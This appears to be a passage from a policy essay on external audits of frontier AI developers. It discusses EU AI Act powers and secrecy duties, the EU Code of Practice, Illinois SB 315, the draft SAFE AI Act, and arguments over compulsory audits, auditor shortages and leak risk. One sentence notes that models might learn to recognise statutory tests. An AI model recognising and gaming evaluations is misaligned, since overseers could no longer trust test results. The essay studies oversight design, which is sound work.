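The European Union has the strongest powers now in force. Under Article 92 of its AI Act, the Commission's AI Office may evaluate a general-purpose AI model if it cannot tell from the documents it has requested whether the developer is complying with the law. It may also do so to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation, but they must be independent of any AI developer. It can demand access to the model,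 including its source code, through an interface or other technical means.

A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum would be €1.2 billion. The Commission has been able to impose these fines since 2 August 2026. It can also require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model.

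Article 78 imposes the duties of secrecy that an NDA would otherwise have to create. The Commission, and anyone else involved in applying the Act, must protect trade secrets, including source code. Authorities may ask only for data that is strictly necessary, and they must keep it secure and delete it once they no longer need it. An expert appointed by the Commission therefore owes these duties by law, and the developer can't use the wording of a contract to keep an unwelcome finding secret. The duty to delete could make it harder to defend a finding years later, so the Commission would have to decide carefully when it no longer needs the evidence.

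Article 92 has large gaps for an embedded audit, though. It covers access to a model but does not mention working in a developer's offices, reading its internal messages or interviewing its engineers. The Act's preamble also suggests that, with some exceptions, the rules don't apply to a model that a developer uses only for internal processes. This exclusion could matter a great deal, because nearly all the agents in the Hugging Face incident were copies of an internal research model.

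The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it, and Meta has declined. Its appendix on external evaluation, which Charnock and colleagues quote, commits signatories to "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations". These evaluators need relevant expertise and good information security, and must agree to protect confidential information. A signatory doesn't need them for a model that is similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed. It can also go ahead without them if it has searched early, for example with a public call lasting 20 business days, and found nobody qualified, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. This second exception is useful because there are few evaluators, but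 a developer may also find that nobody applies because it offers poor terms.

Illinois has gone further than the Code by making audits compulsory. Its governor signed SB 315 in July 2026, and the law takes effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. The passage that Charnock and colleagues quote requires each developer to hire a third party to audit its compliance with the law's section on safety frameworks. The factories in Gujarat also hired their own auditors before the experiment there. A compliance audit may also reveal little about safety, since a developer could faithfully follow a weak framework.

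The SAFE AI Act, the proposal closest to bank examination, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. As of 4 December 2026, it was only a discussion draft in the US Congress with one Republican backer, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* in the AI policy publication Transformer (2026). The act would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. Most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, the evaluators might not arrive until July 2028.

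### Whether audits should be compulsory

The best argument for compulsory audits is that a developer could no longer punish an honest auditor by ending the audits. Compulsory audits would also cover developers that now decline to take part. A company that expects a bad result has the most reason to decline a voluntary audit, so the public learns most about the companies that are least worried. A developer that opens its training records also bears costs and risks that its rivals avoid, and a law could impose these on all developers at once.

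A law could also make audits easier to compare. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that developers grant deep access through individually negotiated contracts whose terms are seldom public, and that developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of results. It recommends a non-profit overseer for auditors, modelled on the board that supervises American accounting firms. The overseer could withdraw accreditation from an auditor who did careless work or let a client shape its conclusions. Governments could start more gently by requiring an audit before they buy a developer's products for sensitive uses such as health and defence.

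Cotra worries that talk of verifying and auditing AI companies is "putting the cart before the horse". Audit methods are not settled, and companies seldom make safety claims precise enough for an auditor to prove wrong. Anthropic said in September that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. If lawmakers wrote today's tests into a statute, developers might still be passing those tests years after models had learned to recognise them.

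There are also too few auditors. METR has six people at Anthropic, and Apollo planned to send six to OpenAI. Teams of that size at ten developers would take 60 people, while METR has about 35 employees in all. If a law requires more audits than qualified people can do, less qualified people will do them. They will tend to check what is easy, such as whether a policy exists and whether the right manager signed it. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns of this kind of "checkbox exercise". A developer could then answer criticism by pointing to its certificate, and would have less reason to invite a more demanding auditor.

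Admitting a few auditors should add little to the risk of leaks for a single developer. If 1,000 employees know a secret and the developer admits six auditors, each as likely to leak it as an employee, the expected number of leaks rises by 0.6 percent. The greater danger is that one auditing body may hold notes from several developers, so that a single break-in exposes them all. According to METR (2026), attackers who probed its systems in May tried to reach internal data through an entry point it had accidentally left exposed, but failed. A mandate would create more organisations in METR's position, and some would be less careful. Keeping the evidence on the developer's machines, as on-site audits already do, removes much of this risk.

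These objections apply mainly to laws that prescribe particular tests or cover too many companies at once. Even without a settled science of AI risk, lawmakers can bar a developer from choosing or dismissing its own auditor, require it to answer requests for records within a fixed time, and let a regulator fine it for refusing. The auditors could keep choosing and improving the tests. If such a law covered only the four largest developers at first, it would need about 24 embedded auditors, and METR and Apollo have already committed half that number.
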